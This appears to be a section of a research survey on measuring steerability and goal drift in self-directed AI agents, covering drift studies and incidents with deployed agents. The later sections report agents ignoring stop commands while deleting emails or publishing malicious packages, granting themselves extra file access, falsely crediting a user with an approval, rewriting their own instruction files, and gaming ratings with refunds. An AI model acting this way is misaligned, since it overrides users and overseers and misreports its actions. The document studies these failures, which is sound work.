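Human attention is the most obvious limit. If an agent runs for a million episodes, a tutor who takes part in 0.2% of them must intervene 2,000 times. At one minute each, that is 33 hours of work, not counting the time spent finding out what the agent can already do. Torne and colleagues reduced the work by training a model on people's comparisons, which took about half as many human answers as having people pick each situation directly. They also found that asking people more often shortened the robot's training but used more answers in total.

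An agent guided only by learning progress will ignore a suggested goal that is still too hard for it. Rehearsal makes the agent keep trying the goal, but this can waste time if the tutor makes mistakes. Suppose a person has suggested 100 goals that the agent hasn't reached, and 90 of them are impossible, such as making an omelette without eggs. An agent following the block-stacking agent's rule would spend about 45% of its independent episodes on the impossible goals. It could limit its attempts at each goal, or ask the person for an easier step.

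An agent can also pursue an injected goal less often after mastering it, because the goal no longer needs rehearsal and becomes one of many on the agent's own list. If the agent draws from that list at random in half of its episodes, it practises each goal about once every 100 episodes when the list has 50 goals. When the list has 50,000, as it did for one of the text-kitchen agents described earlier, it practises each about once every 100,000 episodes, so it has almost stopped pursuing the person's goal even though nobody removed it. Reserving a fixed share of episodes for people's goals would prevent this, although Sheth and colleagues warn that guidance suited to an earlier stage may stop working as the agent and its surroundings change.

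The system also affects what people ask for, because they can only choose among the results it shows them. Suppose someone likes portraits and landscapes equally, but nine of every ten pictures on the screen are portraits. If they choose accordingly, 90% of their choices will be portraits, and counting those choices would wrongly suggest a strong preference for portraits. The system can correct for this by taking into account how often it showed each kind.

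It can't correct a real change in taste in the same way. After weeks of looking at portraits, the person might come to prefer them, and the system would be following a preference it helped create. To detect this, researchers could ask people what they want before and after they guide an agent, and compare any change with that in a group who saw a random selection of results.

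## Measuring steerability and drift in the goals an agent pursues

The experiments on human guidance each measured success differently, so they can't show which kind of guidance changed an agent's goals most. To compare them, an evaluator has to decide whether to measure the goals an agent proposes, the goals it achieves, or what it does when given one fixed goal.

These measures can give different results. Suppose half of the goals a kitchen agent proposes are about cleaning, but it achieves one in ten of those and nine in ten of the rest. Cleaning then makes up only 10% of its achievements. Neither figure shows how the agent cleans, such as whether it clears the counter by throwing away the food. Finding that out requires giving the agent a fixed goal and watching what it does. Arghal and colleagues did this and saw their maze-solving model go out of its way for useless keys.

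### Spread and distance

The simplest measure of spread is the number of different kinds of goal, but it treats a kind the agent tried once like one it pursues all day. Hill numbers, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species, can take frequency into account. If *p*ₛ is the share of goals that belong to kind *s*, the Hill number of order *q* is

*D*(*q*) = (Σ *p*ₛ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*))

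At *q* = 0 this is the number of kinds of goal. As *q* approaches 1 it becomes the exponential of the entropy, −Σ *p*ₛ ln *p*ₛ. The entropy measures how hard it is to guess the kind of a randomly chosen goal. If 70% of a kitchen agent's goals are cooking and 10% each are cleaning, storing and exploring, the count is 4 but the second measure is about 2.6, so the goals are about as varied as if they were divided equally among two or three kinds.

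Colas and colleagues used both measures on LMA3, the agent in the text kitchen, and classified each goal by its first word. Removing step-by-step reasoning from the language model's prompts sharply reduced the diversity of goals. But classifying goals by their first word is crude, since different verbs can describe the same action.

The result also depends on which agents' goals an evaluator pools. Szeider's 18 runs without a task fell into three patterns, of seven, seven and four runs, which gives a diversity of 2.9 out of a possible 3. GPT-5 alone scores 1, because it always chose a project. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five models that chose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another, while most of the models either exploited a single solution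 or performed poorly. Copies of the same model also behaved much alike, so running many copies of one agent may add little variety.

A high diversity score doesn't show that an agent's goals are acceptable. The formula uses only each kind of goal's share of the total, so replacing every cleaning goal with "start a fire" would leave the score unchanged. Adding "start a fire" to the agent's existing goals could raise it.

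To measure whether an agent has moved toward what a person wanted, an evaluator needs a distance between two mixes of goals. One option is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each kind of goal's shares in the two mixes. It equals the fraction of goals that would have to change kind to turn one mix into the other.

### An illustrative steerability score

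A simple score, offered here only as an illustration, is the share of the gap to the requested mix that an intervention closes:

score = (distance before − distance after) / distance before

If cleaning makes up 10% of an agent's goals and a person requests 50%, a rise to 30% shrinks the gap from 40 points to 20, which gives a score of one half. A score of 1 means the agent matches the request, 0 means it is no closer than before, and a negative score means it has moved further away. The score doesn't show why an agent fell short, since one that misunderstood the request and one that resisted it could get the same result.

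It can also hide side effects, as these invented outcomes show:

| Kind of goal | Before | Requested | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 10% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Cooking | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Wasting food | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

Both outcomes score one half, whether the evaluator looks at cleaning alone or at the whole mix. But in outcome B the agent wastes food three times as often, so the evaluator should also report the change in each kind of goal.

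In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) applied a similar score to language models that follow prompts. They gave models statements describing a personality trait, then asked yes-or-no questions about it. Their index divides how far the answers moved toward the trait by the distance between the trait's two extremes. If agreement with the trait rose from 80% to 90%, the index would be about 0.1, while the share of the gap to full agreement that was closed would be 0.5. The index shows how much behaviour changed, while the share of the gap closed shows how much of the request remains unmet. Many models had limited steerability, partly because they began with a strong leaning and moved more easily in one direction than the other.

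Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured side effects directly by asking models to rewrite texts, for example to make them more formal, and tracking changes in formality, reading difficulty, length and variety of vocabulary. They separated errors along the requested direction from movement in other directions. On a scale from 0 (no movement in other directions) to 1 (movement only in other directions), Llama 3.3 70B had a median of 0.72. Adding instructions such as "don't change anything else" didn't solve the problem. Choosing the best of many attempts helped but took a lot of computation, and additional training reduced the errors without eliminating the side effects.

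### What a fair test needs

An agent that sets its own goals may change without any intervention, so a fair test needs a copy of the run without the intervention, as in the replay experiments proposed in 2020. Suppose cleaning would have risen from 10% to 20% anyway. The intervention then accounts for only the rise from 20% to 30%, which is 10 of the 30 points needed to reach the requested 50%, so the score falls from one half to one third.

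The test also needs several random seeds. With 100 independent goals, a measured share of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, which alone makes the score uncertain by about 0.11. The true uncertainty is probably larger because an agent often builds each goal on earlier ones, so one chance discovery can shift all the goals that follow. Collecting more goals from the same run won't reveal that effect.

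Finally, the evaluator should measure the mix of goals again much later. If cleaning has fallen back to 14% after another 10,000 episodes while the untouched copy has stayed at 10%, the score falls to 0.1. The evaluator should classify goals by what the agent did as well as by their labels, in case the labels have changed meaning.

### Drift away from an assigned goal

An agent's goals can also drift when nobody is trying to change them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this in a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 seeds per setting.

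In one 30-step setting, news articles and emails argued for the other goal without ordering the agent to adopt it. In another, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily as a means of reducing emissions. After up to 64 steps, the fund met a financial target, and the agent had to notice this and switch to pursuing low emissions for the last 10 steps. A further setting combined this switch with the hostile articles and emails.

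The researchers scored drift through action and through inaction by comparing the tested agent with a baseline agent that faced no pressure and began with no stocks. The action score is the share of the available budget that the baseline agent put into the right stocks minus the share that the tested agent did. If the baseline agent invested 80% correctly and the tested agent 60%, the score is 0.2. The inaction score is the share of the tested agent's final portfolio still in the wrong stocks minus the baseline agent's share, so 35% against 5% would give 0.3. The researchers set negative scores to zero before averaging, so random variation alone can produce a small positive average.

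Under pressure, agents with a plainly worded profit goal had action scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those with an emissions goal had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling agents that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift. That wording did not prevent drift when agents had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it was slightly slow to sell them in the hardest conditions. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's purchases were almost all correct, but it kept more of its old stocks the longer it had pursued profit.

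To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's own earlier responses with nonsense, drift grew with the number of examples. This suggests the agents were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant. If this explanation is right, an agent that sets its own goals may be hard to redirect after a long run, because its history is full of examples of it pursuing its old goals.

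### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only the older GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably within 30 steps. The newer models then took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In the hardest version, which also required switching goals, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks.

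These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Menon and colleagues measured the current portfolio, so an agent's score could return to zero after a temporary lapse. The earlier action score accumulated over the whole evaluation. Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini reached the assigned goal consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the agent already held.

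In another test, which comes closer to steering, the researchers rewrote the agent's original instructions after 15 steps, changing its goal from profit to low emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. A person who edits an agent's goal partway through a run therefore needs to check that its behaviour has changed too.

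Menon and colleagues also built a hospital simulation, in which most models recovered more easily. The assigned goal was to put insured patients first, and drift meant putting the sickest first. Many people would prefer the agent that drifted. Drift scores measure only how far an agent departs from its instructions, so a low score is reassuring only if the instructions were good.

Coding agents also drift more readily toward some values than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming requests in a row, with ten runs per condition. A standing instruction favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, and in some runs the code contained comments in favour of the other value. When the instruction put speed first and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction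 in every run by the ninth request. It rarely drifted from security toward speed. Grok Code Fast 1, however, gave up privacy when comments stressed the usefulness of the data. Saebo and colleagues warn that someone with access to the code could invent a security concern to stop an agent from following legitimate instructions.

### Telling drift from a sensible change

"Drift" covers several different failures. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which a temporary subgoal takes over, such as when an agent assigned to check answers accepts only those beyond doubt and its team never finishes. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes losing a goal from attaching it to the wrong object. A kitchen agent told to wash the blue pan might forget about washing, or it might wash the red pan instead. Reminding the agent of its goal could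 fix the forgetting but not necessarily the mix-up, and a single drift score wouldn't show which had occurred.

An agent may also have a good reason to change course. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that evaluators still have no standard way to separate acceptable adaptation from drift. One candidate measure, the Goal Drift Index in *SAHOO* (2026), combines changes in meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution, which could also appear when an agent adapts sensibly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, propose separating routine goal maintenance from deliberate revision, which would at least make it clearer when an agent has changed its goal on purpose.

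Drift is harder to measure in an agent that sets its own goals, because the agent is supposed to keep changing them. An evaluator can't treat every departure from the original mix of goals as a failure, so they need a fixed point of comparison, such as a purpose the user has stated or a limit on certain kinds of goal.

### Safety loss when agents change themselves

An agent can also drift because it has changed its own parts. *Your Agent May Misevolve* examines changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow, meaning the order in which the system carries out and combines its steps. The researchers also tried simple remedies:

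| Part | Measure | Before the change | After the change | With a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe responses (Absolute Zero, 7B) | Above 62.8% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Malicious outside code refused (Qwen3-235B) | Not applicable | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

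The remedy for the model was extra safety training. The other remedies were added instructions, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules. All of the remedies helped, but none restored the original level of safety in the cases where the researchers had measured it.

How quickly safety declined depended on whether the agent learned through training or through memory. When models trained on problems they had set themselves, safety fell gradually over 200 training steps. In a simulated customer-service agent that learned only through memory, safety stayed stable for dozens of rounds, then collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Frequent checks would catch the gradual decline early but might give no warning of the sudden one.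 Each check used only ten test queries, so the size of the collapse is uncertain.

The tool experiments tested a different risk, using 25 pairs of tasks in which an agent could build a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, with GPT-4o the worst at 76%. These figures show that the agents built and reused tools carelessly, but without a before-and-after comparison, they don't show that the agents became less safe over time.

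The altered workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favour detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request could be the most dangerous.

### Recovering after a failure

Detecting that an agent has become less safe doesn't make it safe again. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite programs that were supposed to act only with permission. The original program checked permission before every action. To save money, a rewritten version might store the result and check again only when the user's access token changed. The researchers then introduced a new rule that allowed someone else to revoke permission without changing the token. The original program still acted only with permission, but the cheaper version kept acting after permission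 was revoked.

In 22 of 48 histories, the system kept running an unsafe program because it ranked programs by their old test scores, even though its archive already contained a correct alternative. Retesting the stored programs under the new rule eliminated the unsafe choices on the main tests, but 3 of the 48 histories still failed on new combinations of events. All 22 failures came from programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol, though the same problem appeared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a separate task.

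On the main tests, retesting the program about to run left no unsafe programs running at the end, even when the model was still editing an unsafe one. Retesting only the program that the model would edit next did not reduce the number of unsafe programs left running.

Rejecting bad revisions wasn't enough to ensure safety, because a common rule kept the current program running even when it and all the proposed replacements had failed testing. In the direct comparison, returning to the original program restored safety in every such case. This works only if the original is still correct, so Zhang and colleagues recommend retesting it first and pausing the system if nothing passes.

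Models also recovered more programs when they edited the original version instead of the failed one. After six rounds starting from the same 42 failed programs, models that edited the original left one unsafe, compared with 14 for models that kept editing the failed version. This advantage varied between models and was largest for Qwen3 Coder.

These safeguards didn't cancel the benefits of self-improvement. In separate experiments, full testing and tested rollback both ended with entirely correct programs that cost over 43% less to run, not counting the cost of the tests. But the researchers began with a correct program and knew exactly which actions were allowed. If an agent invents new goals, its original version may lack the skills it now needs, and there may be no test for its latest goal.

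### Measures used on self-chosen goals

Researchers have applied only some of these measures to agents that set their own goals:

| Measure | Self-chosen goals | Assigned goals or requests |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of goals | LMA3, Szeider's agents and the models tested by Molinaro and colleagues | Not the main question |
| Movement toward a requested result | No clear example with a requested mix of goals | Personality traits and rewritten texts |
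| Goal-drift scores | No clear example | Investment, hospital and coding agents |
| Safety after self-modification | Models that generate their own practice tasks | Agents that change their memory, tools or workflow |
| Recovery from unsafe revisions | No clear example | Programs that check permission |

The closest thing to a steerability test on self-chosen goals comes from Colas and colleagues, who changed 11 examples in LMA3's prompt, ran five seeds, and compared the results with runs that used the original prompt. They didn't request a particular share of any kind of goal, so we can't calculate a score from the gap between requested and actual shares. A follow-up could copy a trained agent, ask one copy to make half its goals about cleaning, and compare the goals that both copies propose and achieve over several thousand further episodes.

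## Observations of deployed agents that change their own instructions

Users of deployed agents rarely save copies to compare, so when an agent starts doing something they didn't ask for, they have to work out why from logs, screenshots and memory.

Many of these agents keep their instructions in files that they can edit. OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's computer and accounts, inserts a file called SOUL.md into the model's prompt in normal sessions. The documentation recommends using this file for tone, opinions and boundaries, and the default version invites the agent to revise it. An edit to the file can therefore change the agent's later behaviour without retraining.

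Three explanations of a surprising change are easy to confuse, but a complete record would separate them:

| Explanation | What a complete record would contain |
|---|---|
| Lost instruction | A rule that the person gave and that later disappeared from the model's prompt |
| Change by the agent to its own goals | An edit to the agent's goals or instructions that no person requested |
| Human prompting presented as the agent's choice | Messages in which a person asked for the act or the edit |

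### A rule lost from working memory

The email incident that Sheth and colleagues cite is the clearest case of a lost instruction. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported it in February 2026 and posted screenshots. The programmer Simon Willison quotes her as saying she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which compresses the agent's working memory, and this erased the instruction.

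At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It kept running commands, one of them with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She then ran to the computer that hosted it. Fortune (2026) reports that she lost her entire inbox, while *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports that the agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails.

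The lost rule explains why the agent began deleting emails but not why it continued after Yue objected. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the agent as ignoring her commands, but the model may not have received them in time, because the program may have held new messages back until the current task finished. Yue had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but she wasn't sure whether she had missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

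Afterwards, the agent edited its own MEMORY.md file, whose contents survive compaction, as 3DTested notes. An agent that can edit its own files can therefore help preserve a person's instructions as well as undermine them.

In a second OpenClaw incident collected by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the agent suggested publishing dummy packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, for educational purposes. It obtained the user's credentials, published malicious packages to the live library and carried on after the user told it to stop. The user then couldn't remove the packages because the agent had caused problems with the account's two-factor login. The evidence is an email exchange with a malware expert. There is no transcript of the session, so it is hard to check how much of the plan came from the agent.

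### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In early 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. A long post on the agent's blog then accused him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave this incident 8 out of 9 for strength of evidence of scheming or related behaviour, the highest score in their collection.

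The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, in a statement that Shambaugh reproduces in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had asked the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, but denied requesting the attack or reading it before it appeared. Most of the operator's messages were very short, such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it only to "act more professional". The operator could have shut the agent down but left it running for six more days.

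The agent's SOUL.md file called it a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down or let people intimidate it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the agent acted outside its instructions. That seems too strong, because the file also instructed it to push back when it thought it was right, so the post looks more like a harmful reading of its instructions than a departure from them.

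It is less clear who wrote the instructions. The operator didn't know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared and assumed, in a statement quoted on Hacker News, that the file had gradually changed after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for agents. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author. The file also contained an instruction to notify the user of any edit, which Shambaugh counts as evidence that the operator wrote most of it. But the operator paid so little attention that they could easily have missed a notice.

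Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that an operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person pretending to be an agent wrote it. The 75% includes both the case where the operator wrote the agent's instruction file and the case where the agent had rewritten it, so it isn't the probability that the agent changed its own goals. He thinks a mixture of the two is most likely. A dated history of the file could show whether the agent changed it, but the operator published only one version.

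### Agents' accounts of their own edits

Hazel_OC, another agent on Moltbook, posted that it had found a line in its SOUL.md that it did not remember writing. It had been comparing its files at the start of each session. According to Live in the Future's *One AI Agent Rewrote Its Own Personality 12 Times in a Month*, the agent made 12 of the 14 edits in 30 days and its user made the other two. M-CARE's *Audience-Driven Shell Drift (ADSD)* (2026) reports 23 edits in four weeks, of which 48% were prompted by upvotes and similar reactions on Moltbook, 17% were directed by the user and 13% originated with the agent.

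Both accounts rely on the agent's own posts. An OpenClaw agent begins each session with only the memories in its files, so it wouldn't remember adding a line even if its user had asked for it. Its failure to remember a line is therefore not evidence that it acted alone. Saved versions can prove that a file changed, but the agent's stated reasons for the edits may be guesses. The case is more useful as an example of how to detect changes than as evidence of what caused them.

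An agent can also lose its goals through its own editing mistakes. An agent called Bob keeps a file of ideas for what to work on when its other tasks are blocked. In April 2026, one of its edits reduced 248 lines of this file to a single bullet point, according to *Silent Corruption* (2026), a post on the agent's own blog. Nothing crashed, but three systems that relied on the file stopped working, and the problem went unnoticed for hours, until a later session. The text could be restored from version history. The edit was apparently an accident, but it changed what the agent might choose to do next.

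Frequent edits make such mistakes hard for a user to spot. Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) documents a research deployment in which three agents made 707 edits to text files in 22 days. Only 77 of those edits came from the sessions that researchers examined as case studies.

Other agents changed their permissions or invented an instruction. In one incident collected by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, a Gemini agent edited a settings file to give itself write access to code it was only supposed to read. In another, Claude generated a message approving the launch of a website, launched the site, and then told the user that they had written the message. The evidence for these cases is mainly posts and screenshots from users. If the second account is accurate, Claude presented its own decision as the user's, whereas the usual problem is that people present behavior they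 prompted as the agent's choice.

Developers can also change an agent's behaviour without noticing. Live in the Future relays a consultant's account of a lending agent that began to skip income checks in 20% to 30% of cases. Its developers had adjusted its prompts, tools and model, and no single run looked wrong. The account is second-hand and doesn't name the lender, but it illustrates why it helps to check what people changed before attributing new behaviour to the agent.

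### Behaviour over time on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a discussion site where agents post, comment and vote. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents there for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and converged on the norms of particular communities. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers more than 4 million posts by about 185,000 active agents over eight months, and finds many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities.

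These results fit Hazel_OC's story about upvotes, but a change in what an agent posts doesn't prove that its goals have changed. The model may be imitating the popular posts in its prompt, or its owner may have asked it to get more attention. Posts alone don't show what the owner requested or whether the agent edited its instructions. An owner can disconnect an agent from the site, but anything the agent has saved to its own files will remain until someone removes it.

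It is also unclear how much of the activity came from agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes no human users take part, but *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that checks on whether a person or an agent ran an account were weak or absent. Shambaugh cites an early estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity. If that is roughly right, human participation may explain some of the resemblance to human communities.

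Agents on Moltbook can also replace their own instructions with text that others have written. A commenter on Hacker News described a Moltbook "religion" that agents join by running a script, which rewrites their SOUL.md and adds tenets such as "The Soul is Mutable". The comment doesn't establish how many agents ran the script, or whether their owners told them to.

### Public trials of self-chosen goals

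An agent's claim that it chose its own goal is weak evidence unless we can also read the messages it received. For example, 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that after Wikipedia's editors banned an agent, it wrote of its article topics, "I chose them". Its operator could still have suggested them.

AI Village provides better evidence because its organisers publish the message that starts each round. The project gives language-model agents their own computers, memory files and a group chat. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it began with four agents and now has 27, which run eight hours a day. The organisers usually assign a goal, but in several rounds they have told the agents to choose their own.

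AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* reports that in one early free round, the agents spent most of their time documenting software bugs that were probably their own mistakes. When the organisers offered another free week in October 2025, they asked the agents not to report supposed bugs or choose anything that involved creating documents or spreadsheets. According to AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 then made generative art, OpenAI's o3 tried to build a bot that fetched NASA's astronomy pictures, and GPT-5 archived AI research papers.

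This informal test of vetoes on self-chosen goals had mixed results. No agent seems to have made bug reports its main project again, though several still blamed the software for their own errors. But by the third day, Claude Opus 4.1 had switched from researching online courses to writing a document on AI ethics, despite the request to avoid documents. A language model wrote the summary of the week, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes. There was also no comparison group without the vetoes, so the shift away from bug reports may have had another cause.

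In December the organisers told the agents to pick something entirely new and to record this in their memory (AI Digest (2025)), so humans steered even the agents' free choices. The agents' surroundings also seem to have influenced them, since the projects listed on AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* include a timeline of the Village, a map of its agents' collaborations and a quiz that matches visitors with an agent. During a free round in February 2026, the agents found that several uploads they had counted as successful had silently failed (AI Digest (2026)).

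The organisers could end each round by announcing the next goal, and they controlled when the agents ran. People outside the project had less control. Willison describes an unwanted email in which a Village agent thanked the programmer Rob Pike for his contributions to computing, and stopping the agent afterwards couldn't unsend that email.

### What incident counts can't measure

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for posts with images or shared conversations from October 2025 to March 2026. Language models filtered 3.4 million posts down to 183,420 and then scored those, which left 698 distinct incidents. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion alone doesn't easily explain the increase. But OpenClaw and several more capable models came out during this period, so people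 may have been using more agents.

The incidents reported on X cannot be used to calculate a rate, because nobody has session counts for them and many users never post about the incidents they encounter. An agent with more reports can still have a lower rate. For example, 50 reported incidents in a million sessions is half the rate of 10 in 100,000. The evidence is also often thin, since 516 of the 698 incidents received the lowest qualifying score.

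Totals also vary with the method of collection. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). The observatory that grew out of the search of X recorded more than 300 in July alone (Eastern Eye, 2026). METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44, of which 18 come from METR's own evaluations and 21 from Anthropic's safety reports on its models. The 21 rely on Anthropic's own account, and a company that discloses more will appear to have more failures. METR can't rule out that companies missed or didn't report much more severe incidents.

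Incident reports are also a poor way to compare designs. Protecting Yue's rule from compaction might have prevented the deletions, but nobody ran a second agent on the same inbox with the rule protected. Only a controlled comparison could measure how much protecting the rule would help.

But these reports reveal conditions that experiments often leave out. Yue's agent passed weeks of trials because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Rathbun's operator had given it a public blog and barely read what it wrote. Controlled studies of self-modification can separate causes more reliably, but they only cover conditions their designers think to include, such as a very large inbox or an inattentive supervisor.

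### How close these agents are to open-ended learning

Most of these agents worked within a purpose that a person had set. Yue's agent had a specific task, while Rathbun's could choose which bugs to fix. The Village agents had more freedom during their free weeks, but only until the organisers announced another goal. These agents keep what they learn mainly in notes and files, as the coding assistants on the simulated island do.

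Goal-setting without human direction also doesn't guarantee continuing novelty. Changkun Ou, a developer, let a group of agents run a software project for a week. One agent set new goals after each round, and the others wrote, tested and documented the code. The agents kept working throughout, but their changes shrank from substantial features to renamed variables and adjusted log formats. This is one developer's account of one system. An open-ended system would have kept producing surprises, but an observer of this one would soon have learned to expect another trivial edit.
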